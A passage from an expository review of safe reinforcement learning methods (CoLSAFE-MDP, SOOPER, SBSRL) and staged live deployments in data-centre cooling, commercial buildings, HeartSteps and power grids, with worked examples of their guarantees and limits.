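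SafeOpt can jump from any permitted setting to any other. A vehicle on Mars has to drive through the places in between, and it may be unable to drive back. CoLSAFE-MDP, the algorithm that Murali and colleagues designed, takes this into account. Each state s has an unknown reward and an unknown safety value g(s), and the system receives a noisy measurement of both when it visits. It must never enter a state where g(s) is below a threshold h. The algorithm certifies a new state s when three conditions hold:

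1. There is a certified state s′ for which l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h.
2. The system can enter s from the certified area.
3. It can return from s to the certified area through states that pass the first test.

Here l(s′) is the lower end of the confidence range for safety at s′, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that safety can change per unit of distance.

In the team's test on Martian terrain, safety is minus the tangent of the slope, so steeper ground has a lower value. The threshold is −0.554, a slope of 29 degrees, and L is 0.08 per grid cell. Suppose a rover has taken 20 measurements in and right beside one cell, averaging −0.30, a slope of about 17 degrees. The algorithm allows an error of 0.08 because some measurements come from neighbouring cells, and another 0.046 for noise, so the lower end of the range is −0.426.

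| Cell to certify | Distance | Lowest plausible safety | Above −0.554? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the measured cell | 1 | −0.506 | Yes |
| Diagonally adjacent | 1.41 | −0.539 | Yes |
| Two cells away | 2 | −0.586 | No |

With one measurement instead of 20, the allowance for noise would be 0.27, so the rover could not certify any of these cells. It therefore has to measure familiar ground repeatedly before it can move on.

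The third condition makes little difference for a rover on open ground, because the rover can usually reverse. It matters more in an industrial plant, where a state may be harmless in itself but lead only to dangerous ones.

To expand the certified area efficiently, the algorithm considers certified states that border uncertified states that might be safe. It sends the system to whichever of these certified states has the most uncertain safety, along a path inside the certified area. Once the uncertainty is low enough everywhere in that area, the system switches to earning reward. Murali and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the system never enters an unsafe state in either phase.

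They also prove that the final policy comes within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy, where β is the error the user accepts. With these settings, β must exceed 0.08. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee therefore allows a loss of at least 16 out of a possible 100.

### Results on Martian terrain

For the Mars test, Murali and colleagues used a 40-by-40 grid of terrain data from an orbiting camera, in which one-sixth of the cells were too steep. They compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes.

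| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |

The 1,979 certified states can't all be different safe cells, because a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,333 are safe. Murali and colleagues do not explain this number, but they use it to claim that the algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe states. The difference between one violation and none is also too small to show which algorithm is safer.

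The saving in computing time is clearer. The work needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations. CoLSAFE-MDP replaces it with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same short time to update however many there are. However, the algorithm expands its safe area more cautiously and needs more steps. That may be a good trade for a rover with a weak processor. But at a plant where decisions are made every 15 minutes, ten seconds of computing matters little, while each additional trial takes another 15 minutes and may cost money.

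CoLSAFE-MDP also takes the transition function as known. The rover's algorithm is given that driving north moves the rover one cell north, and has to learn whether the ground there is safe. The plant's engineers, by contrast, know that demand above 1,000 kW is dangerous, but not what demand will be after a price rise. CoLSAFE-MDP can therefore expand a safe area, but it does not correct a transition model, and correcting the model was the reason for exploring the plant.

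Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, had already applied similar reasoning to an unknown transition function. They assume that the same action has similar results in similar states. Suppose a price rise cut demand from 1,050 kW to 980 kW, and each 1 kW difference in starting demand changes the resulting demand by at most 1.5 kW. From 1,060 kW, the same price rise must bring demand to between 965 and 995 kW, so the controller may try it. From 1,070 kW, the resulting demand could be as high as 1,010 kW, so the controller has to wait for more data.

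If its assumptions hold, this method is guaranteed never to enter an unsafe state, so users don't have to choose an acceptable probability of failure. But it works only where an action in a given state always has the same effect, which is not true of households. Bıyık and colleagues tested it in two simulated worlds with one-dimensional states, and they note that the number of states to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

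### SOOPER and its fallback policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an algorithm that does learn an unknown, partly random transition function. They call it SOOPER. Its main safeguard is a fallback policy, a cautious policy that takes over when the learning policy looks too risky. It works as follows:

1. Engineers supply the fallback policy, which they may have trained in a simulator or on logged data. It has to stay within budget under every transition model they consider plausible.
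2. From the data so far, the software fits a model that gives a prediction μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each action. Any model that stays within βσ of μ counts as plausible, where β sets the level of confidence.
3. The software calculates a pessimistic cost Q(s, a). This is the expected cost of taking action a now and following the fallback policy ever after, with a penalty of λσ added at every step.
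4. Before each real action, the software adds Q(s, a), suitably discounted, to the cost the system has already incurred in this run. If the total is below the budget d, the system takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses.
5. Between real runs, the learning policy practises inside the fitted model, where it may try anything. It earns extra reward for visiting states in which the model is uncertain.
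6. The system carries out the new policy on the real equipment, adds the results to its data, and returns to step 2.

To see how the check in step 4 works, suppose a plant is allowed to overload its lines for an expected 10 minutes per run and has already used 4. A new switching action, followed by the fallback policy, is predicted to add 3 minutes of overload, and the penalty for uncertainty adds 2. The total is 9, so the controller takes the action. If the penalty were 4, the total would be 11 and the fallback policy would take over. The same action may pass later, when data from other runs have reduced the uncertainty.

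The check resembles a safety filter, which blocks or replaces any action that would break a limit, but it also tracks how much of the budget is left. The controller can use the remaining budget to visit states that the fallback policy would avoid.

In step 5, a simulated run ends as soon as the check would bring in the fallback policy, and the learning policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. This rule encourages the learning policy to find plans that earn more than the fallback without triggering it. When Wendl and colleagues removed the rule, costs stayed high on two test tasks because nothing in the simulated practice discouraged the policy from relying on the check.

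SOOPER could free the plant with four neighbourhoods from its trap, using disconnection as the fallback policy. If only a network trip counts as harm, and a failed price rise always ends in an orderly disconnection, then price rises use none of the budget. The bonus for uncertainty would encourage the controller to try them, and after some evenings it would learn that they usually work. If a failed price rise might trip the network, the check would block the rise until data from less dangerous evenings had ruled out the worst models.

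### What Wendl and colleagues prove

Their safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within budget in every run from the first to the last. The second theorem concerns regret, added up over N runs and measured against the best policy that respects the budget. It grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N

apart from constants and logarithms. Γ measures how much information the runs could possibly provide about the unknown transition function, and it grows with N. The average regret per run goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, which happens when the unknown function is smooth enough.

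Some earlier methods guarantee only that the final policy is good, and may perform arbitrarily badly until then. ActSafe, for example, explores without regard to reward before it starts on the task. A regret bound over the whole learning period is more useful to a grid operator, who has to keep supplying electricity while the system learns.

The safety theorem requires a very large penalty λ. Its formula includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99. For a state with 11 measurements, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and β = 2, the formula gives a λ of about 8,500. An accumulated uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 8.5 to the predicted cost, and the system would use the fallback policy almost all the time. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues found that higher values of λ kept costs down more reliably but reduced reward.

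### From simulated tasks to a real race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks from Safety Gym and a benchmark that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built for their study of real-world obstacles. They trained each fallback policy under slightly wrong dynamics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then let the system learn under the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks. Three competing methods started from the same policies, and on each task SOOPER performed about as well as, or better than, any of them that also stayed within budget.

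For these figures, the team usually averaged the cost over 128 attempts. "Within budget" therefore means that the average cost was within the limit, though some of the 128 attempts may have gone over. The theorem's guarantee also applies to the average.

The fallback policy helped with learning as well as safety. In one task, a robot had to reach a target half the usual size. A simple braking fallback kept the robot within budget, but the robot learned more slowly than it did with a fallback trained on the larger target. When the learning policy started from scratch, it failed to learn the task in 200 runs.

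The team then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive round three tyres to reach a goal. The controller acts 60 times a second, and both its commands and its position readings arrive late. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and its measured cost stayed within budget throughout. In a second version, the team trained the fallback on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within budget.

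The system learns on a real car, at a speed that leaves no time to ask a human. But the cost function measures the car's kinetic energy when it hits a tyre, so a crash counts for much more than a light touch, and the car can touch tyres and still keep to the budget. That is a reasonable standard for tyres and a small car. An operator who wanted no contact at all would have to define the cost differently and would probably see slower learning.

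### Checking the plan against many sampled models

The uncertainty penalty in SOOPER has a drawback. Suppose the model cannot tell whether demand will be 700 or 800 kW. Both are safe on a plant that can supply 1,000, yet the penalty applies anyway. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this by testing the plan directly. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete transition models at random, adjusts each to fit the data, and looks for a policy π whose expected cost satisfies

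J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f_1, …, f_M

The margin Δ allows for the difference between the real system and the closest sampled model. If demand stays below 1,000 kW in every sampled model, the differences among them do no harm.

SBSRL also handles exploration differently, by maximising reward while requiring each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy already meets this minimum, the system does no extra exploring. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it, because there is then little left to learn safely.

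The proof requires enough samples that at least one is likely to be close to the truth, and that number grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. If the formula's two constants, for how irregular the real dynamics are and how close a sample has to be, are both 1, then 95 per cent confidence takes about 109,000 samples for seven quantities and about 44 million for eleven. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their simulations with Gaussian processes and found that far fewer than the theory requires were enough. On two standard tasks, the pendulum and the pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its budget, while a version that checked only the average prediction exceeded it on both.

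They also used the race car. This time the state and action had 45 dimensions, including recent readings to make up for the delays. That is too many for Gaussian processes, so the team used five neural networks. After preparation with 25,000 recorded steps, the car learned over 75 runs, in three repetitions. It improved on its starting policy within a budget that allowed minor contact with the tyres. The version that used only the average prediction incurred higher costs. In simulation, over 25 training runs on each of several tasks, SBSRL stayed within budget and earned more reward than SOOPER.

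Vignola and colleagues state that the version with neural networks is a heuristic to which their theorems do not apply. The car is therefore evidence that the approach can work, but not a guarantee that it will work on another machine. Several of the same researchers at ETH Zurich worked on both algorithms, so an independent test on different hardware would be valuable.

Methods that extend a known safe region can also miss good policies. The optimality proof for SBSRL covers only policies that the system can reach from its starting policies through an unbroken series of safe ones. If a small change to the plant's switching plan is dangerous and a large one would be excellent, the controller may never reach the large one.

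### What has to be true for the guarantees to hold

The next table compares what engineers must supply in advance and what they get in return.

| Method | What the system learns | What it needs in advance | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLSAFE-MDP | Which states are safe and rewarding | Transition function, safe starting states, Lipschitz constant | Every state it enters |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Transitions without randomness | Safe starting states, two Lipschitz constants | Every state it enters |
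| SOOPER | Transitions with randomness | Fallback policy, smoothness constants, resets | Expected cost of each run |
| SBSRL | Transitions with randomness | Rough model, a policy safe under it with room to spare, smoothness constant, resets | Expected cost of each run |

The smoothness constants are hard to obtain. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined programs based on SafeOpt. As far as they could find, every earlier program had replaced the valid confidence range with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which lost the guarantee. In their experiments, the true values fell outside such ranges even in fairly easy cases.

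A valid range requires an upper limit on the RKHS norm, which measures how irregular the unknown function is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, and when they set it too low, significant safety violations followed. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which reports the same work at greater length, says it is unclear how to find the limit in practice. The theorems for SOOPER and SBSRL both assume that the limit is known.

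Fiedler and colleagues recommend using a Lipschitz constant instead, since engineers can sometimes work one out from physics or an accurate simulator. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) disputes that a Lipschitz constant is much easier to obtain, and proposes estimating the norm from data with a statistical guarantee.

Suppose the Martian rover's terrain includes a crater edge where the slope rises from 17 to 31 degrees between one cell and the next. Safety falls by 0.30, nearly four times as much as L = 0.08 allows, so the algorithm certifies a cell that is too steep. If the engineers raise L to 0.30 to cover such edges, the lower end of the range for the gentle cell drops to −0.65. The rover can then certify nothing from that cell and stays near its starting point. Engineers face the same choice with power networks that trip at a threshold, where a constant low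 enough to allow exploration is wrong near the threshold.

By comparison, greater statistical confidence requires only a small increase in the error allowance. Reducing the rover's permitted chance of ever entering an unsafe cell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000 widens the allowance from 0.126 to 0.137. Showing the same thing by counting would require about 60,000 complete missions without a failure. The smoothness assumption removes the need for nearly all of those missions. But the 1 in 20,000 figure does not include the chance that the assumption is false, which is likely to be much larger for a real plant.

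Calibration is a related difficulty. The theorem for SOOPER holds only if the real system always stays within the range of plausible models. In practice, the software measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in their tests, including some with kinds of noise that the theory doesn't cover. But networks trained on the same records can still make the same wrong prediction about a state missing from those records, and the penalty for uncertainty is then too small in a state where it is needed.

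The fallback policy has to work from any state that exploration reaches, not only from the usual starting states. At the plant with four neighbourhoods, disconnecting streets is a plausible fallback on overloaded evenings, because operators have done it many times. It is less plausible once a line has failed and its load has moved to other lines. If nobody has a safe policy for that situation, the software must predict the danger while disconnecting streets still works.

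SOOPER and SBSRL also assume that each run starts afresh, and both teams name learning without resets as an open problem. The race car, for example, must be returned to its starting position after every attempt. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives safety and near-optimality guarantees for a system that learns unknown dynamics in one continuous run, so resets are not necessary in theory. A power plant gets something close to a reset every night, when demand falls and the lines cool, but not if an evening's trial damages a transformer that takes months to replace.

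## The case for learning in deployment by small supervised steps

The guarantees of safe reinforcement learning depend on smoothness constants and fallback policies that engineers may not have. Some engineers who run learning systems on real equipment do without the guarantees. They let the system change a few settings within narrow limits, keep the old controller ready to take over, and widen the limits as results come in. They argue that nothing can replace data from deployment and that those data can be cheap enough to collect.

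### Learning from consequences

Reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will gain most of their future ability from their own interaction with the world, because human records contain only what humans already know. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. They add that no fixed method of producing artificial data can replace this interaction for long, because an improving system outgrows it.

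Silver and Sutton also object to a common form of human supervision, in which an expert scores an action before seeing its result. A system trained on such scores can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They would instead base the reward on what happens after the action, as when someone eats a cake and says whether it was good. At the plant with four neighbourhoods, an operator who believes that households ignore prices would give every proposed price rise a low score, but meter readings an hour later would show whether demand fell.

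Most of the successes they list, including Go, chess, poker and Gran Turismo, come from games or simulators, where mistakes have no real-world consequences. They acknowledge that these methods did not carry over from simulation to open-ended reality. The examples are therefore good evidence that learning from experience is powerful, but they do little to show that a system can learn this way safely and cheaply on a live plant.

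Silver and Sutton accept that systems acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They expect trial and error to gradually correct a badly chosen reward, but this works only if people can recover from the early mistakes. They also suggest that the slowness of physical trials may improve safety by limiting how fast an AI system could improve itself.

### When the world changes after launch

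A model can also go out of date. Silver and Sutton point out that a fixed system cannot adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people behave.

Suppose the plant's engineers were right at launch that a price rise works with probability 0.1. Many households then buy thermostats that respond to prices automatically, and the probability rises to 0.7. A controller with a frozen policy keeps disconnecting a neighbourhood on every hot evening, at a cost of 10, when a price rise would now cost 5 on average. With 40 hot evenings a year, it loses 200 a year, which more accurate data at launch would not have prevented.

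The controller has to give old records less weight than new ones. If it counts them all equally, and the logs contain 1,000 old price rises of which 100 worked, it needs more than 200 new price rises at the new success rate before its estimate passes 0.2. It also has to keep trying price rises, because the change could come in any year.

A little exploration may be enough to detect the change. Suppose again that the old records count for only ten evenings with one success, so that two successful price rises would change the policy. If the controller raises the price on 5 per cent of hot evenings, or two a year, the chance that both trials succeed is 0.49, so it has about an even chance of detecting the change in the first year.

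### How HeartSteps learned from one deployment to the next

Gazi and colleagues describe live learning as a cycle. During a deployment, the algorithm learns and adjusts its decisions. Between deployments, people analyse the data, estimate which actions had which effects, and redesign the system before deploying it again. In a clinical trial, the algorithm may update its estimates, but researchers often have to fix its design beforehand because changing it midway would invalidate the results.

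Their case study is HeartSteps, which uses phones and wearable devices to encourage people to walk. Its four deployments so far have involved sedentary adults in the American Midwest, people with mildly raised blood pressure in the Northwest (twice), and adults with obesity in the Southwest. At each decision time, the system either sends a suggestion or sends nothing. Like other health apps, it has to limit its experiments to avoid losing users.

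The first deployment had no learning algorithm. At each decision time, the software had a 60 per cent chance of sending an activity suggestion and otherwise sent nothing. It recorded information such as the time, location, weather and recent activity, and counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Because each choice was random, the researchers could rule out the possibility that suggestions seemed to work only because the software sent them in good weather. Researchers using the hospital records on sepsis cannot rule out such explanations in this way.

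Randomising with known probabilities also makes the records more useful for judging a new policy. For a single decision, the importance-sampling weight can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5, whatever the new policy recommends, but over 18 decisions in a row it can reach about 15 million. The data are therefore much better for estimating the immediate effect of one message than the effect of months of messages.

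In the second deployment, an algorithm learned online. Each participant had a separate contextual bandit, a learner that estimates the immediate reward of each action in the present situation and ignores how the action changes later situations. One person's data would have been too few and too noisy to support a full model of those later effects. But the effects matter, since every extra message may make the person less receptive to the next. The team therefore used everyone's data from the first deployment to build one Markov decision process and estimate the long-term value of each action. The reward in the new deployment was

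log(steps in the next 30 minutes) + estimated long-term value

The first term came from the participants' own data, and the second came from earlier participants' data. The first deployment also helped the team choose which information to include in the state, set the algorithm's starting beliefs, and build simulators for comparing designs before launch. Gazi and colleagues say this approach probably introduced some bias, because the two groups differed. But it also meant the algorithm had less to learn from each new participant.

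The team also never let the probability of sending a suggestion get close to 0 or 1, so the algorithm continued to try both sending and not sending. This probably made the system somewhat less helpful to its users at the time, but it produced better data for the next version.

Between deployments, the researchers removed suggestions that didn't work, added sensors and changed the outcome they wanted to improve. A learning algorithm can't make these changes on its own, because they alter its actions, states and reward. Gazi and colleagues explain how knowledge passed from one version to the next, but they don't say how much more people walked as a result.

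The same method would suit the plant with four neighbourhoods. If its operator tossed a coin on each of 40 hot evenings a year to choose between a price rise and a disconnection, it would collect the 21 price rises missing from its logs in just over a year. The coin would also stop the operator from raising prices only on the hottest evenings, a practice that had made the old records misleading.

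### Google hands over its cooling in stages

Google's data centre cooling software is an early industrial example of a staged rollout. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes software that only made recommendations. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted how efficiently the centre would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the software could avoid recommendations that would break operating limits. Staff switched the recommendations on and off in a live data centre, and cooling used 40 per cent less energy when the recommendations were on.

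Operators checked and carried out these recommendations themselves, and told the developers that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' limits. A local control system then checked the chosen action again. If the software broke a limit, the plant switched smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also hand control back to conventional rules at any time.

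The developers restricted the software to a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings, and planned to widen the range later. Over nine months, the energy saving grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million.

The comparison was with the centres' own past performance, so it can't separate the effect of learning from the effects of other changes. The nine months included a winter, and one operator was impressed by how the software used cold weather to produce colder water. Both accounts also come from the developers.

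Rawat doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it was more than a predictive model. The label matters little for the cost of learning in deployment, because the software acted on a live plant and its developers credit the growing savings to the additional data.

### Three hours of exploration against a week of logs

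*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate experiment at Google that compared live exploration with logged data. A controller adjusted the fans and water valves of many dozens of cooling units on a server floor. It used a transition model to plan ahead, carried out only the first step of the plan, and planned again 30 seconds later. The researchers trained the model in three ways and ran each version for about a day.

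| Source of the training data | Amount | Cost of power and water while on target |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes within safe limits | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Logs of the existing controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| Always following the current best plan, within safe limits | 3 hours | 140.4 |

The controller trained on the logs was worse than the one trained on three hours of exploration, even though the logs contained 56 times as much data. The old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset from the temperature of the incoming water, so a model trained on their logs could learn that relationship without learning what the fans and valves did. The controller that had always followed its current best plan was the most expensive, which shows the problem of the untried price rise occurring on real equipment.

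Differences in weather or computing load could have distorted a comparison of three single days. But when Lazic and colleagues separated the results by water temperature and server load, random exploration gave the lowest cost in all four groups.

During exploration, each fan and valve moved up or down by a small random amount every 30 seconds, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. The team also limited the size of each change, partly to avoid wearing out the equipment. Where there are no past records, they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

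### Live trials in two commercial buildings

The best-documented cooling trials took place outside Google, at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran them with the building-management company Trane and describe them in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many settings had never varied, and the predictions of networks trained on its records often did not depend on the settings. The team eventually trained only on data from its own software, BCOOLER, although it had about ten times as much from the old controller.

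BCOOLER worked as follows:

1. Each day, it retrained ten neural networks on data up to that day.
2. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the operators' limits.
3. For each combination, the networks predicted energy use and measurements such as water temperature. BCOOLER kept the combination only if μ_c + σ_c ≤ u for every limited measurement, where μ_c is the average prediction, σ_c is how much the networks disagreed, and u is the upper limit.
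4. On 95 per cent of occasions, it chose the combination with the lowest μ_E + σ_E, where μ_E is predicted energy use and σ_E is the disagreement about it.
5. On the other 5 per cent, it chose at random, favouring combinations with a low μ_E − σ_E.

Suppose the networks predict that setting A will use 500 kW, give or take 10, and setting B 505 kW, give or take 30. In normal operation, the scores are 510 and 535, so BCOOLER picks A. When it explores, the scores are 490 and 475, so it favours B, which might be much better. If B is wasteful, the software can choose again five minutes later. At this rate, BCOOLER explores about 14 times a day, always with settings that have passed the check in step 3.

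The engineers did not let the learner make the slowest decisions. A chiller, the machine that cools the water, should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run. The order in which they started had effects lasting weeks, and the team left it out of the experiment. The networks then had to predict only 15 minutes ahead, or three steps, which left little time for errors to accumulate. Excluding the slow decisions made the problem much easier, partly because it removed the long-delayed effects that made the problem sequential.

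The building's operator had to turn on a switch before BCOOLER could take control. Control returned automatically to the old system if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no allowed action, and a person then had to turn the switch on again.

BCOOLER and the old controller took turns, one day each, for three months at each site. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on measurements, about equally often. The savings may understate what a typical building would gain, because the engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial.

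Savings grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues can't say how much of the growth came from learning. They had also fixed software faults, and cooler autumn weather may have left more room for improvement.

The trial also shows how quickly a fixed model of a building can go out of date. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it when someone cleans them, and sensors drift. At times, a chiller's sensor read 2 degrees Fahrenheit higher than the sensor on the main supply, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 degrees to deliver water at the permitted maximum of 45. A model that relied on the chiller's sensor would have wasted energy by overcooling the water.

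BCOOLER made about 13,000 decisions per site over three months of alternating days. Even if none had caused a serious failure, that record would show with 95 per cent confidence only that serious failures happened less often than about once every 15 days of operation.

### What followed, and what may be missing

Jim Gao, who co-wrote both DeepMind accounts, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres. In 2026, GeekWire reported that Phaidra had been testing and deploying a method for preventing heat spikes with the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested the two approaches on heating and cooling in homes.

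Published savings are probably higher than typical savings, because people are more likely to write up a success than a trial they abandoned. Suppose the true saving is 5 per cent everywhere, measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and only trials with above-average results are published. The published average would be 9 per cent. Abandoned trials are also likely to hold the most useful information about harm.

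The design of a trial can exaggerate savings too. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) describes this problem in trials of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) control. If a trial covers only a few rooms, for example, neighbouring rooms may take over some of the cooling, so the building as a whole saves less than the trial suggests.

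### What made the exploration tolerable

The remote-controlled race car that learned with SOOPER in 2026 improved by driving on real hardware, and it operates much faster than a cooling system. For AlphaProof, a software agent, the proof checker applies the same rules in training and in use, so what AlphaProof learns in training carries over fully.

| Case | Time between decisions | Undoing an action | Limits on exploration | Backup | Usual harm from an error |
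|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling, 2018 | 5 minutes | Change the settings back | Operators' limits, checked twice | Operators and conventional rules | Wasted energy |
| Server floor | 30 seconds | Change the settings back | Safe range and small changes | A new plan every 30 seconds | Wasted energy |
| Commercial buildings | 5 minutes | Change the settings back | 59 limits on settings, 24 on measurements | Conventional controller | Wasted energy or slight discomfort |
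| HeartSteps | Long enough to count steps | Impossible, but one message matters little | Limits on the probability of sending | The user can ignore it | Annoyance |
| Race car | 1/60 second | Return the car to the start | Budget for expected cost | Fallback policy | Contact with a tyre |
| AlphaProof | Computer speed | Discard the proof | Rules of formal logic | None needed | Wasted computing |

Slow dynamics helped the cooling systems because a person had time to notice a problem and take over, but the race car and AlphaProof succeeded without them. In all six cases, however, an ordinary error does little harm. A software agent can lose this advantage when it leaves its practice environment. Silver and Sutton expect agents to operate computers through the same interface people use, where a mistaken email or payment may be impossible to undo.

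### A power network

On a power network, a price rise can meet these conditions, because an operator can cap its size, reverse it, and disconnect a neighbourhood if the price rise fails. Switching a heavily loaded line doesn't meet them, because the network may trip before anyone can react. A careful operator could therefore let software learn about prices on the live network while keeping line switching under conventional control.

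The plant with four neighbourhoods could introduce price rises in stages. During the first summer, the controller would only make recommendations, and engineers would compare its predictions with actual demand. Next, the controller would raise the price in one neighbourhood on randomly chosen evenings when there was spare capacity, and measure how far demand fell. It would try price rises on overloaded evenings only after this test, with an operator ready to disconnect a neighbourhood. In the last stage, it would act alone, with the old rules as a backup.

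Small steps reduce the harm from each trial, but the results of one stage could still be misleading about the next. Households may readily turn off appliances on a mild evening but keep their air conditioning on during a heatwave. And if price signals make thousands of households shift their consumption to the same time, a trial in one neighbourhood won't reveal the resulting surge.

Cooling software can run in many buildings at once, as Waymo's software runs in many robotaxis, but a city has only one grid. At one decision every five minutes per building, a hundred buildings would produce 300,000 decisions in just over ten days, though the total is informative only if the buildings are similar.

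### A hospital

Hospitals have some of the same protections. Software can enforce maximum doses and rule out drugs that a patient is allergic to, and a doctor can overrule it. But slow dynamics are a disadvantage here because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out, the effects of a treatment may take hours or months to appear. If a sepsis policy sets doses every four hours and harm takes a day to show, the policy will make about six more decisions before anyone sees the first mistake, and some of the harm may be permanent.

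Medicine has an established way to experiment under supervision. Gazi and colleagues describe adaptive trials, in which an algorithm gradually assigns more new participants to the treatments that have worked best so far. These trials usually involve one decision per participant, so they avoid most of the difficulties of long sequences of decisions.

For sequences of decisions, researchers could restrict exploration to choices on which doctors already disagree, such as when to start vasopressin in septic shock. With consent from patients or their representatives, researchers could randomly assign each patient to one of two start times that different doctors would have chosen. No patient would then receive a treatment outside current practice. For the same reason, the trial could not discover a treatment that no doctor would consider, the kind of discovery Silver and Sutton hope for.

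## Can safe limits be stated in advance? Evidence from electricity grids

Safe reinforcement learning and learning by supervised steps both need someone to state in advance what must never happen and which actions might cause it. Electricity grids are a good test because engineers have written such limits for decades. Engineers can state how much power each line may carry, but they are less sure how an action will affect that line once customers, protective equipment and other companies respond.

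### How one overload can black out a city

A transmission grid carries power over high-voltage lines between substations, where lines, generators and customers connect. Power divides among all the routes according to the physical properties of the lines, so operators can't simply send it down one of them. Each line has a current limit, because current heats the metal and a long overload can damage it permanently.

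*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to relieve an overloaded line. The first is switching, where operators change how equipment connects inside a substation so that power flows along other routes. This costs almost nothing because they only have to operate a switch remotely. The second is redispatch, where operators have one power station produce less and another produce more, and compensate the owners.

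Suppose three identical lines bring 240 MW into a city, 80 MW on each, and each can carry 100 MW. A storm brings down one line, so the other two have to carry 120 MW each. Protective relays, which disconnect equipment before it overheats, disconnect one of the two. The last line then has to carry all 240 MW, so its relay disconnects it too, and the city loses power.

To prevent such cascades, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. Under this rule, the three lines together may carry 200 MW, not 300.

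The N-1 rule is a safe limit that engineers can check before anything fails, but they don't have time to check it for every action they might take. The largest test grid in RL2Grid has 186 lines and about 73,000 possible switching actions. Checking each action against the loss of each line would take 13.6 million calculations. At 1,000 calculations a second, that would take nearly four hours, and a decision comes up every five minutes.

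### What engineers know and what they have to guess

Grid operators have equipment ratings on file, and the equations for power flow are reliable. Software can calculate the load on each line from the output of every generator, the demand at every substation and the position of every switch. Most of the uncertainty is in those inputs and in what happens next.

Household response to prices and the state of local lines are both uncertain inputs. According to NS Energy, companies that run local networks in many parts of Germany often know very little about individual lines. The industry estimates household demand from a standard daily profile, as if all homes behaved alike. Homes with solar panels and batteries behave differently, and a researcher quoted by NS Energy says the profile now produces serious errors.

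Relay settings can also differ from what the operator's model assumes. If the model assumes a relay will tolerate a small overload for ten minutes, but the real setting is one minute, an action that looks harmless can start a cascade. The limits on switching are also uncertain. Marchesini and colleagues note that specialists disagree about how often a switch can operate without wearing out.

The rule that no line may exceed its rating is easy to state, but whether a particular action will keep every line within its rating has to be predicted, and the prediction may be wrong.

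### Learning to run a simulated grid

Most research on this problem uses Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. The simulator calculates power flows in five-minute steps and can include maintenance, random line failures and batteries. A run ends early if the grid can't meet demand or breaks into separate parts.

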